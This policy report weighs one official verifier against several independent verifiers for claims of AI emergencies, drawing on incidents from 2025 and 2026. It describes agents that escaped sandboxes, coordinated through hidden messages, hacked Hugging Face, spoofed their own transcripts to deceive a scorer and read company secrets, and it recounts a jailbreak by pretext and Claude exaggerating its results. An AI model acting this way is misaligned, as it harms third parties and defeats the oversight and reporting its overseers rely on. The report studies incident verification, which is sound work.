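# Several independent verifiers or one official body for checking AI emergency claims

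## What is an AI emergency claim, and who could verify it?

An AI emergency claim is a public or official statement that an AI system has caused, or is about to cause, harm serious enough to justify extraordinary measures. Those measures might be emergency powers at home, sanctions against a foreign state, or an order to shut down a company's models. The government, company or other party making the claim (the claimant) may gain something if people accept it, which is the reason to want a verifier, a body that examines the evidence and states whether the claim holds. A country or group of countries could give the job to a single official verifier and treat its finding, by law or agreement, as settling the facts. Or they could use parallel verification, in which two or more verifiers examine the same claim and each publishes its own finding.

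Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made something close to an AI emergency claim on 12 November 2026, when he said in a speech that the hackers who had disabled refrigerators in French supermarkets had used a Chinese AI model. "Probably the worst of all worlds, the Iranians using a Chinese model," he added, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. The term fits only loosely because he asked for no emergency powers. But he called Chinese models dangerous, and he had something to gain from being believed, since his department had helped draft the latest American export curbs on China, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported a week later.

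### Four things to establish

Bessent's remark bundles four assertions together, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The easiest part of this claim to verify is that the attacks happened. They hit about 700 French supermarkets and the public blood bank. The intruders got into centralised fridge controllers, which contractors use to read temperatures over the internet, and set off long defrost cycles until food spoiled. Bessent spoke of 150 shops, so even a claim about a real event can get the numbers wrong.

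The spoiled food is not evidence that an AI system was responsible, because a person can change the settings on an exposed controller unaided. Such evidence would have to come from the attackers' machines, a developer's usage logs or an intelligence service, and Bessent offered none in public. A day later, International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) described the claim as not yet independently substantiated. Yin's *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (2026) quoted a Chinese professor making the same complaint. It ran in the Global Times, a state newspaper that is not neutral, but it agrees with the American outlet on this point. On 27 November, the official Chinese science newspaper 科技日报 was still calling the accusation baseless slander in *污蔑中国AI攻击欧洲制冷系统毫无根据* (2026), though a denial from the accused side proves no more than the accusation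 does.

"Caused" also covers both people using an AI system as a tool, as the Iranians supposedly did, and the system doing harm that nobody asked for. In October, the US standards institute, signals intelligence agency and cybersecurity agency drew this distinction in voluntary guidelines, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator has imposed. (They call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term.) The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cyber incident targets a computer system. If an adversary directed the action, for instance by hiding commands in a text that the agent read, the agencies count it as instructed and do not treat it as the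 primary cause of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) interprets the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic test model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. To tell such a case from a hijacking, a verifier needs to see what the agent had read beforehand, as well as the damage and a list of the agent's actions.

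A verifier would also need to establish which system was used, who built it and who ran it. The Vietnamese report *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc* (Báo Mới, 2026) notes that Bessent did not name the model. The company that built a model and the people who ran it may be in different countries. France's foreign minister blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran's foreign ministry rejected the charge. If anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its developer may have had no part in the attack and may have no record of it. Justifying retaliation against China would therefore require different facts than justifying it against Iran.

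Last, a verifier has to establish how severe the harm is and whether it is continuing. An attack that is still spreading might justify cutting systems off, whereas a finished one calls for repairs and prosecutions. By early November, supermarkets in at least nine other European countries had reported similar attacks, with more than 100 shops affected on 2 November alone, and Germany and Greece followed. Báo Mới described the link to the French attacks as unclear. Sometimes a verifier has to forecast the harm. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose eight criteria for escalating an incident to other governments. They first check whether AI was a causal factor, and later rate the harm on a five-level scale. But they would escalate without waiting for confirmed harm if a model has helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear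 weapons, if someone has stolen its weights, or if its developer has lost control of it.

A verifier that returned one word, "confirmed", for the French claim would mislead everybody, because the attacks were real and the rest is open.

### What the two errors cost

Emergency powers usually depend on a finding of fact. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 permits emergency regulations only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions, requires an unusual and extraordinary threat whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States. Identifying whose AI system was involved can therefore be a legal requirement as well as a technical problem. In both countries the executive makes the finding, so the office that claims there is an emergency can also be the one that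 decides whether the claim is true. Courts tend to defer to that decision.

A false confirmation, in which a verifier accepts an untrue claim, can give a government powers on a pretext. The standard historical example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident. In August 1964 the US Congress authorised force in Vietnam after reports of two attacks on American destroyers, but historians now generally hold that the second never took place. Congress did not repeal the resolution until January 1971.

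The opposite error is a missed emergency, in which a verifier rejects or fails to confirm a true claim and the harm continues. This can easily happen with AI systems because people outside the developer may see nothing for a long time. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other firms disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late. In some cases they did so only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Gomez and Machado warn that if harm must be confirmed before anyone escalates, escalation for thefts of weights and some weapons threats will typically come after the damage has become severe and irreversible. Requiring a single verifier to have more proof before confirming a claim reduces the risk of false confirmation but makes a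 missed emergency more likely.

### Who could check, and what they may want

An official body is best placed to get evidence. A legislature can give it power to demand logs and question staff, and it can read intelligence that no outsider will see. But it also answers to a government that may be making the claim. The nearest American candidate is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced models, which co-wrote the October guidelines. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) relays an Associated Press finding that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent head, according to the fuller text in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. A body of that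 size would struggle to investigate a large incident alone, even if it were independent.

Another state's institute does not work for the claimant, and it may know what the model can do from testing it before release. But it has no right to see logs or question witnesses abroad, and it works for a government with its own alliances and trade interests. A British finding on a US claim against China would be a diplomatic act, even if the scientists didn't intend it as one.

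Academic laboratories can try to reproduce the event by rebuilding the environment, running the same model and checking whether it behaves as the claimant alleges. A successful reproduction shows that the system could behave this way, which is weaker than showing that it did. For a closed model, the laboratory also needs the developer's permission to run it. Researchers who depend on that permission, or on the developer's grants, have a reason to judge the developer leniently. They also have a reason to prefer striking results to dull ones.

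The developer has the most complete technical record, including the weights, the instructions and the transcript of what an agent did, but it mostly cannot see what happens downstream. Gomez and Machado found that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. The developer also has the most obvious motive to play down a finding because, as Hoefer observes, a candid report of what failed and who knew about it is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. Rival developers have the same technical skills but the opposite motive.

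Civil-society investigators (non-profit evaluators, journalists, independent security researchers) work from outside, using victims' accounts, public traces and leaked documents. They cannot compel anyone to talk, but they do find things that insiders missed or kept quiet, such as the influence campaigns that only national intelligence services and investigative journalists brought to light. They also have their own interests in gaining attention, attracting donors and advancing the causes they campaign for.

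A verifier with such interests is captured when it comes to serve those it checks, or those who fund or appoint it. Adding verifiers with different funders guards against this only to the extent that they are really separate. Verifiers that share evidence, methods, tools, staff or sponsors can go wrong together, which is called correlated error. If an institute, a university and a newspaper all work from the one log file that a developer chose to release, their agreement adds little to what the developer said.

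### Four arrangements

These verifiers can work alone, side by side or under one roof. The table sets out four ways to organise them.

| Arrangement | Who examines the evidence | What the public gets | If examiners disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official verifier | One body, with its own staff | One finding, which law or agreement treats as final | The dispute stays inside the body |
| Uncoordinated parallel verification | Any verifier that can get hold of evidence | Several findings, at different times | No rule applies; each audience chooses |
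| One lead investigator with participants | A lead body, while others with a stake see the evidence and comment | One report, with dissents attached where the rules allow | The lead decides, and the dissent goes on record |
| One body using several laboratories | Separate laboratories, which test the same material without conferring | One finding, issued by the body | The body applies a rule fixed beforehand |

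Both ways of combining a central body with several verifiers are already used outside AI. Air-crash investigations have a lead and participants, and chemical weapons inspectors send samples to several laboratories.

The decision rule, shown in the last column, turns several findings into one outcome and can determine what that outcome is. Suppose that two verifiers confirm a claim and a third rejects it. There is an emergency under a rule of "any one" or "a majority", but not under a rule of "all". If nobody has fixed a rule, a party can choose or quote whichever verifier gives the answer it wants, a practice known as verifier shopping. The dispute over the French refrigerators does not yet have a verifier. Washington accuses a Chinese model, Paris accuses Iran, and the Chinese press and Tehran deny the charges. All of these are parties to the dispute, so a verifier would have to be someone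 else.

### What exists in late 2026

Governments announced many mechanisms in the autumn of 2026, but according to public accounts, none includes a mandate to verify an AI emergency claim.

The US proposed the US-China incident channel on 20 September, when Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents grave enough to count as national security events. He presented it as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it at the White House a few days later, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides would also exchange good practice on testing models before release,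 according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Azerbaijani agency Report, working from the official text, reported in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) that he said the countries were still creating the channel, and that each would use it to notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

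That design does not fit the French case, in which Bessent publicly accused the other side's model. A line for each country to report its own accidents has no obvious place for an accusation, and neither account of the speech mentions any duty to answer one, share logs or admit inspectors. The Shenzhen summit of 19 November changed little. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, and Bessent's own summary, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was about keeping humans involved in military decisions.

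The main new body in the United States is the White House Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In early October it told AI companies that they must report and remedy incidents, but the announcement specified no way to monitor compliance and no penalty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The charter set a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the system through which laboratories warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Participants discussed no new laws or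 rules at the meeting.

The agencies' guidelines of 16 October ask developers to preserve model weights and test environments as far as an investigation needs them, and to voluntarily share details of control incidents with CAISSI and a centre at the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Preserving this material would help any later verifier a great deal, since most of the evidence in an AI incident is data that someone can delete. But developers send these reports to the government, and the published accounts don't mention anyone responsible for checking them and publishing a finding.

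Later news has not changed this. At the Force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on reporting standards, and officials discussed legal relief to encourage openness. Accounts differ on who would get that relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg, describes limits on liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for the companies hit by such attacks, which fits CNA's account of the meeting better. Only the relief Bloomberg describes would make developers more candid. The Justice Department has also formed a task force, which includes the FBI, to coordinate AI investigations, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task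 Force* (2026). Prosecutors can compel evidence, so this task force is perhaps the closest thing to a fact-finder, but they look for crimes and belong to the same executive branch that might be making the claim.

In early December, the companies that had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The committee will judge whether companies keep to the accord, which is a different job from verifying an emergency claim.

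The remaining candidate is an international body that has only been proposed. About 400 scientists asked for one in a letter in October 2026, but the letter gives nobody a mandate. An older text, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), shows what such a body might do. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, and called for an international body to bring national safety authorities together, with incident reporting and contingency plans. It separately called for research, funded by many governments and philanthropists, into ways for states to check safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states. An emergency claim is a claim that a system is unsafe, but the tools the statement lists, such as audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips, could help to test both kinds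 of claim.

The United States seems unlikely to consent for now. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation of AI, or anything else that might control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A body that only established facts would not be a regulator, but his administration would probably treat it as one if its findings could trigger a shutdown.

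## What have the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 shown?

Companies, victims and outside researchers investigated the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 without an official mandate, and in a few cases more than one of them investigated the same event. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face investigated as the victim, and OpenAI as the developer whose agents had carried out the attack. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, sent in a joint team. All three investigations produced published findings, so readers can see what each added and where they disagree.

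### The attack

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to break in through it. To prove it succeeded, the agent retrieves a "flag", a piece of data the program protects. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

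Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents stuck on such tasks began to probe Artifactory, a store of software packages and one of the few services they could reach. They found that they could leave each other messages in its folder names. They also used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. On 11 July, an agent used a malicious dataset to make a Hugging Face server run its commands. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of the company's servers.

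### Three investigations

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. After working through more than 17,000 logged events, the company concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the intrusion from end to end. It was right that an AI system was responsible, but it did not know which model was involved or whose system it was. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken, or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Both guesses suggest an attacker who meant harm, but nobody had ordered the attack. If a government had announced that week that a hostile state was attacking American companies with AI, the published evidence would have been consistent with that claim.

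OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. In the last week of July, Hugging Face published a longer technical timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's description of recovering about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used. OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published its full report on 26 August. On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented the METR and Redwood team's findings. Both groups posted that report on their own websites, but the two copies describe a single investigation.

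| Investigator | Evidence it had | What it lacked or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from its own servers, and later the agents' logs on an outside sandbox | The agents' reasoning and, at first, any idea whose they were |
| OpenAI | Its own systems, staff and training records, going back to the spring | Any sign of who the victim was, until 20 July |
| Wijk and colleagues | More than 70,000 messages and files from the board, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, use of the main model, and events before 26 June or after 13 July |

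### How the two companies found each other

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 17 July, as an ordinary customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they searched files the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform and found Hugging Face credentials. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel these, they learned that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this detail from the Black Hat talk. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account.

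The best argument for separate investigations in this case is that Hugging Face and OpenAI each gathered evidence before knowing about the other's. Hugging Face had found traces of an attack but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved, but it had not identified a victim. Because they had worked separately, the match between their evidence was very unlikely to be a coincidence or a shared mistake.

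Later agreement between the reports is weaker evidence. For example, OpenAI and METR both put the first command on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00 on 11 July. But Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in, so on those points their report may only repeat what the companies had already published.

### What only one of them found

METR and Redwood counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face had seen many short-lived sandboxes and could count actions, but it could not tell how many agents were responsible for them. OpenAI counted 41 servers on which agents had run code and four stolen repositories, but gave no figure for agents. The public therefore learned from two outside groups that hundreds of agents had coordinated, a fact that matters for judging how serious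 the event was.

The investigators also disagree about what the agents wanted. Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the solutions to the test, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. OpenAI gave the same explanation and treated the attack as a case of "reward hacking", in which a model gets its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. Wijk and colleagues concluded the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

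Their main reason is that the agents hardly needed the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generates its flags and could produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would read each transcript and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. (OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have just handed in the flags.) They therefore thought they still had to make a faked success look real, and their messages from the days before the attack are mostly about that.

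The figures on motive are less clear-cut than the conclusion. METR had an AI model tag the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, but also 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' transcripts. Limited to one main motive per agent, it tagged about 60 with the scorer and about 30 with solutions or transcripts. The researchers did not have time to check the tags in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. So Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts were probably incomplete rather than wrong. Hugging Face had a good excuse, since it could see agents downloading test data but could not read their reasoning. OpenAI, however, had the transcripts and had been receiving METR's drafts since the start of August.

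The difference matters because stealing answers is a familiar fault in AI training, whereas agents working together to deceive the system that checks them is more alarming. A developer has a reason to prefer the milder description, though OpenAI may not have chosen it for that reason. The press can overstate the severity instead. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called the attack an elaborate cover-up. But the METR team found that the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always directed at the automated scorer, and that agents discussed hiding anything from people only rarely and weakly.

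### The altered transcripts

Only METR and Redwood reported that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts that investigators were reading. An agent acts by issuing commands, and the transcript records each command and its output. Some agents broke out of their container into the surrounding virtual machine and set up a background process there that could intercept a command and run a different one instead. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then wait, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" and comes back immediately.

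Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases were small tests, and the steps needed to set up the trick remained visible. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out, since a good forgery is designed to be hard to spot.

OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding. Perhaps OpenAI's monitors read a different log, or OpenAI meant attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which METR also thinks failed. The published reports do not show whether either explanation is correct, and METR could not have addressed OpenAI's statement because it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

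A falsified transcript can cause correlated errors, because it can fool every verifier that reads it. The remedy is a second record that the agent did not control, such as the logs on Hugging Face's own servers. Even those logs need careful checking, because the agents had also reached parts of Hugging Face's systems.

### What rests on OpenAI's word

OpenAI's own account of the weeks before the attack contains the facts most damaging to it. Its agents had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents then overloaded Artifactory, which went down on 4 July. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the service and let the tests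 resume on 7 July. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance at that time, and conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July, agents broke out into its own infrastructure and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud store. A company bent on hiding its failures would have left much of this out. But METR's remit excluded the quality of OpenAI's investigation and everything after 13 July, and although it extended back to 26 June, the team saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. The public's only detailed account of whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack is therefore the company's own.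 Forlini notes that this account omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents, and that the company did not answer her question about it.

### How independent was METR's work?

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, joined under contract by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at roughly 400,000 dollars.

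OpenAI set the period under investigation. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR answered that the impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. That is probably true, and it is also a comfortable answer for OpenAI. The agreement left out some less comfortable questions from METR's earlier proposal, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

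OpenAI could strike any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, down from more than 100 in METR's private version, and removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. METR's one safeguard was a statement at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR made corrections and changes to emphasis and tone.

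The investigators say in a footnote that their work relies on good relations with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", though they stand by their substantive conclusions. This unusually frank footnote describes a mild form of the pressure that leads to capture.

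The handling of the data was more encouraging, although it could easily have gone otherwise. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 280 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR wanted to know how much of the attack these covered, and could check because it also had the messages from the board. It drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written those 15, but could find only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts it had provided held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

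By then METR had offered to publish on the data it had, as long as it could state the gap, and OpenAI had chosen that option because a fuller set would take longer to assemble. After METR's second draft said that the team might be missing important events, OpenAI invited it back and supplied a further set of about 1,200 transcripts. This set overlapped with the first and came from a simple search that METR could understand and check. METR repeated the test and traced well over 95% of the messages to agents in its data. It did not discover the falsified commands until this third visit.

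If the investigation had ended on 31 July, as planned, it would therefore have missed one of its most important findings. METR could not compel OpenAI to hand over anything, and could only tell the public how much it had not seen. This seems to have been enough with OpenAI, which wanted a credible report, but it might not be enough with a developer that does not want one.

METR also depended on OpenAI for its tools. The transcripts were far too long to read, so the team delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a malicious code submission with a misleading label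 without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

Hugging Face had run into a related problem in July, when it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. Their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. OpenAI's filters also obstructed METR until OpenAI lifted them. A verifier that expects to investigate a developer against its will would benefit from having a capable model of its own ready, preferably one the developer did not make.

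METR was independent enough to contradict its host on the motive and to publish the falsified transcripts. But it did not examine OpenAI's conduct, or see or check OpenAI's report. OpenAI drew on METR's work when writing that report, so a reader might take the two documents as confirming each other and wrongly assume that someone had independently checked OpenAI.

### Anthropic's incidents and a shared contractor

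Anthropic's models were also involved in incidents during tests in 2026, and the company searched its records to count them. The first scan missed a batch of transcripts, which surfaced while Anthropic was preparing material for METR's planned investigation of the incidents. A fourth incident followed the three it had already disclosed.

So the prospect of an outside check exposed a gap before the check had produced anything. People review their files more carefully when they know someone else will read them. This supports having a second investigator, but not necessarily several, because a single official body with the right to demand transcripts should have the same effect. The effect might even be stronger, since the body would not need the developer's invitation.

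Irregular, a contractor that runs security tests for AI developers, ran tests that were involved in several incidents at more than one company. If the same contractor set up the tests behind three developers' reports that their models attacked real systems, a fault in its methods could explain part of the pattern. The reports would therefore not be three separate pieces of evidence that models in general are prone to such attacks. Irregular has the right skills to be a verifier, but it would be an awkward choice because it would be examining its own work.

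This applies to official testers too. Wijk and colleagues mention that improvised message boards have turned up in incidents involving other companies' agents, and they point to an August 2026 incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. The report covers unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet during cyber tests, and it is useful evidence that OpenAI's agents were not an isolated case. A government body that runs such tests sees the behaviour first-hand, but it then has an interest in how people judge the precautions.

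### A claim that outsiders could not check

The espionage case that Anthropic announced in November 2025 had only one investigator, the company itself. Anthropic said that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. It believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got round the model's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, people stepped in only at a few decision points in each campaign, and a small number of the attacks succeeded.

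Anthropic had records of how the hackers had used its model, but it was less well placed to know who they were, and it published little that would let anyone else judge. It did not name the targets or release indicators of compromise (internet addresses, file signatures and similar traces that defenders use to check whether the same attacker has reached their systems). Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, took the lack of indicators as a sign that the company did not want to be called out, and thought that existing defences would probably detect the tools described. Others doubted that the AI had been as autonomous as Anthropic said. The day after publication, the company had to correct one claim about speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

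Anthropic said that it had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Security teams commonly defend withholding the indicators of an attack by saying that publishing them shows attackers what to change, and that defenders can share them privately. This is a reasonable way to protect victims, but it doesn't help the public or foreign governments find out whether the claim is true.

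Some of the report's admissions make it more believable. Anthropic said that criminals or spies had misused its product, and that Claude had exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented credentials that did not work. Companies seldom make up things that embarrass them. These admissions support the account of the hacking, but not the accusation against China. Anthropic has argued publicly for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it had some interest in that accusation being believed. The hacking probably happened much as described, but the attribution to China rests on the company's word.

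The claim had political effects within days. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, cited it in calling for urgent regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being played by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. Neither could check the facts, so they argued about Anthropic's motives. The Hugging Face incident did not lead to a similar argument, mostly because the victim had published its own evidence before the developer commented.

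### How incidents came to light

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, observed in a September 2026 brief that incidents had come to light in several different ways, as the cases here show. Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the attack on its servers. OpenAI noticed its agents' activity on 19 July because of an alert about a different set of actions. Anthropic found its missing transcripts while preparing for an outside investigator. Some developers disclosed breakouts only after independent researchers had found them.

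Closing any of these routes would probably mean more missed emergencies. If the United States had relied on developers alone to report incidents in July, it would not have learned of the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended, when OpenAI worked out its own part in it. The incidents support having many sources of evidence more strongly than they support having several official verifiers. A country could accept reports from victims, developers, researchers and journalists and still have a single official body decide whether a claim is true.

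These incidents also lacked most of what makes an emergency claim difficult. Nobody used any of them to ask for emergency powers, and no shutdown or sanction depended on whether there had been 700 agents or 70. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the developer agreed about the basic facts from 20 July on, and both wanted to establish them. The disagreement over motive did no harm, because nobody stood to gain by quoting one answer and ignoring the other. None of the incidents is known to have been a false alarm, so they provide little evidence about which arrangement would catch one.

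OpenAI announced its role one day after discovering it, and publication came four weeks after METR's first visit. OpenAI decided at each stage what the investigators could see. It might have behaved differently if a government had been threatening to shut down its models. With its business at stake, it would have had a strong reason to consult lawyers before disclosing anything.

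## How much does a second or third verifier reduce error?

Nobody has measured how often verifiers of AI emergency claims go wrong, so any calculation must assume error rates. Suppose a verifier has a 10% chance of confirming a false claim and a 20% chance of failing to confirm a true one. Adding verifiers of the same quality can lower both figures, but how much depends on the rule for combining their verdicts and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

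### Three verifiers that err independently

Errors are independent if one verifier's mistake doesn't change the chance that the others make one. Suppose three such verifiers examine a false claim, and each has a 10% chance of confirming it. If one confirmation is enough, the claim fails only when all three reject it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, so the chance of false confirmation is 27.1%. If all three must confirm, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If a majority is enough, the chance is 2.8%, which is the sum of the chance that exactly two err (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%) and the chance that all three do (0.1%).

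For a true claim, the ranking of the rules reverses. Under "any one", the emergency goes unconfirmed only if all three verifiers miss it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. Under a majority rule, it goes unconfirmed if at least two miss it, which has a probability of 10.4% (9.6% for exactly two misses plus 0.8% for three). Under "all", a single miss blocks confirmation, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 48.8%.

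No rule minimises both errors, because every rule must count a split finding as either a confirmation or a rejection. Counting it as a confirmation catches more emergencies but also confirms more untrue claims. Of the three rules, only a majority produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single verifier, but it misses 13 times as many emergencies as "any one" and confirms 28 times as many untrue claims as "all".

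This compromise isn't possible with only two verifiers. If either can confirm a claim alone, false confirmation rises to 19% and missed emergencies fall to 4%. If both must confirm, the figures are 1% and 36%. The second verifier is still useful because it will disagree with the first on 18% of untrue claims and 32% of true ones, and a disagreement is a good reason to call in a third. Calling in the third only when the first two disagree gives the same results as a majority of three.

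### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the general case for majorities in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his result that a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting odd sizes only), with the probability approaching certainty as the group grows. Five verifiers with the error rates above, deciding by majority vote, would wrongly confirm 0.9% of untrue claims and miss 5.8% of emergencies.

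The theorem requires that all members have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that their errors are independent. If members differ in competence, a larger group can be less accurate than a smaller one. For example, if one verifier errs 5% of the time and two others each err 30% of the time, a majority of the three errs 11.1% of the time. The public would do better to rely on the most accurate verifier alone, if it could identify that verifier.

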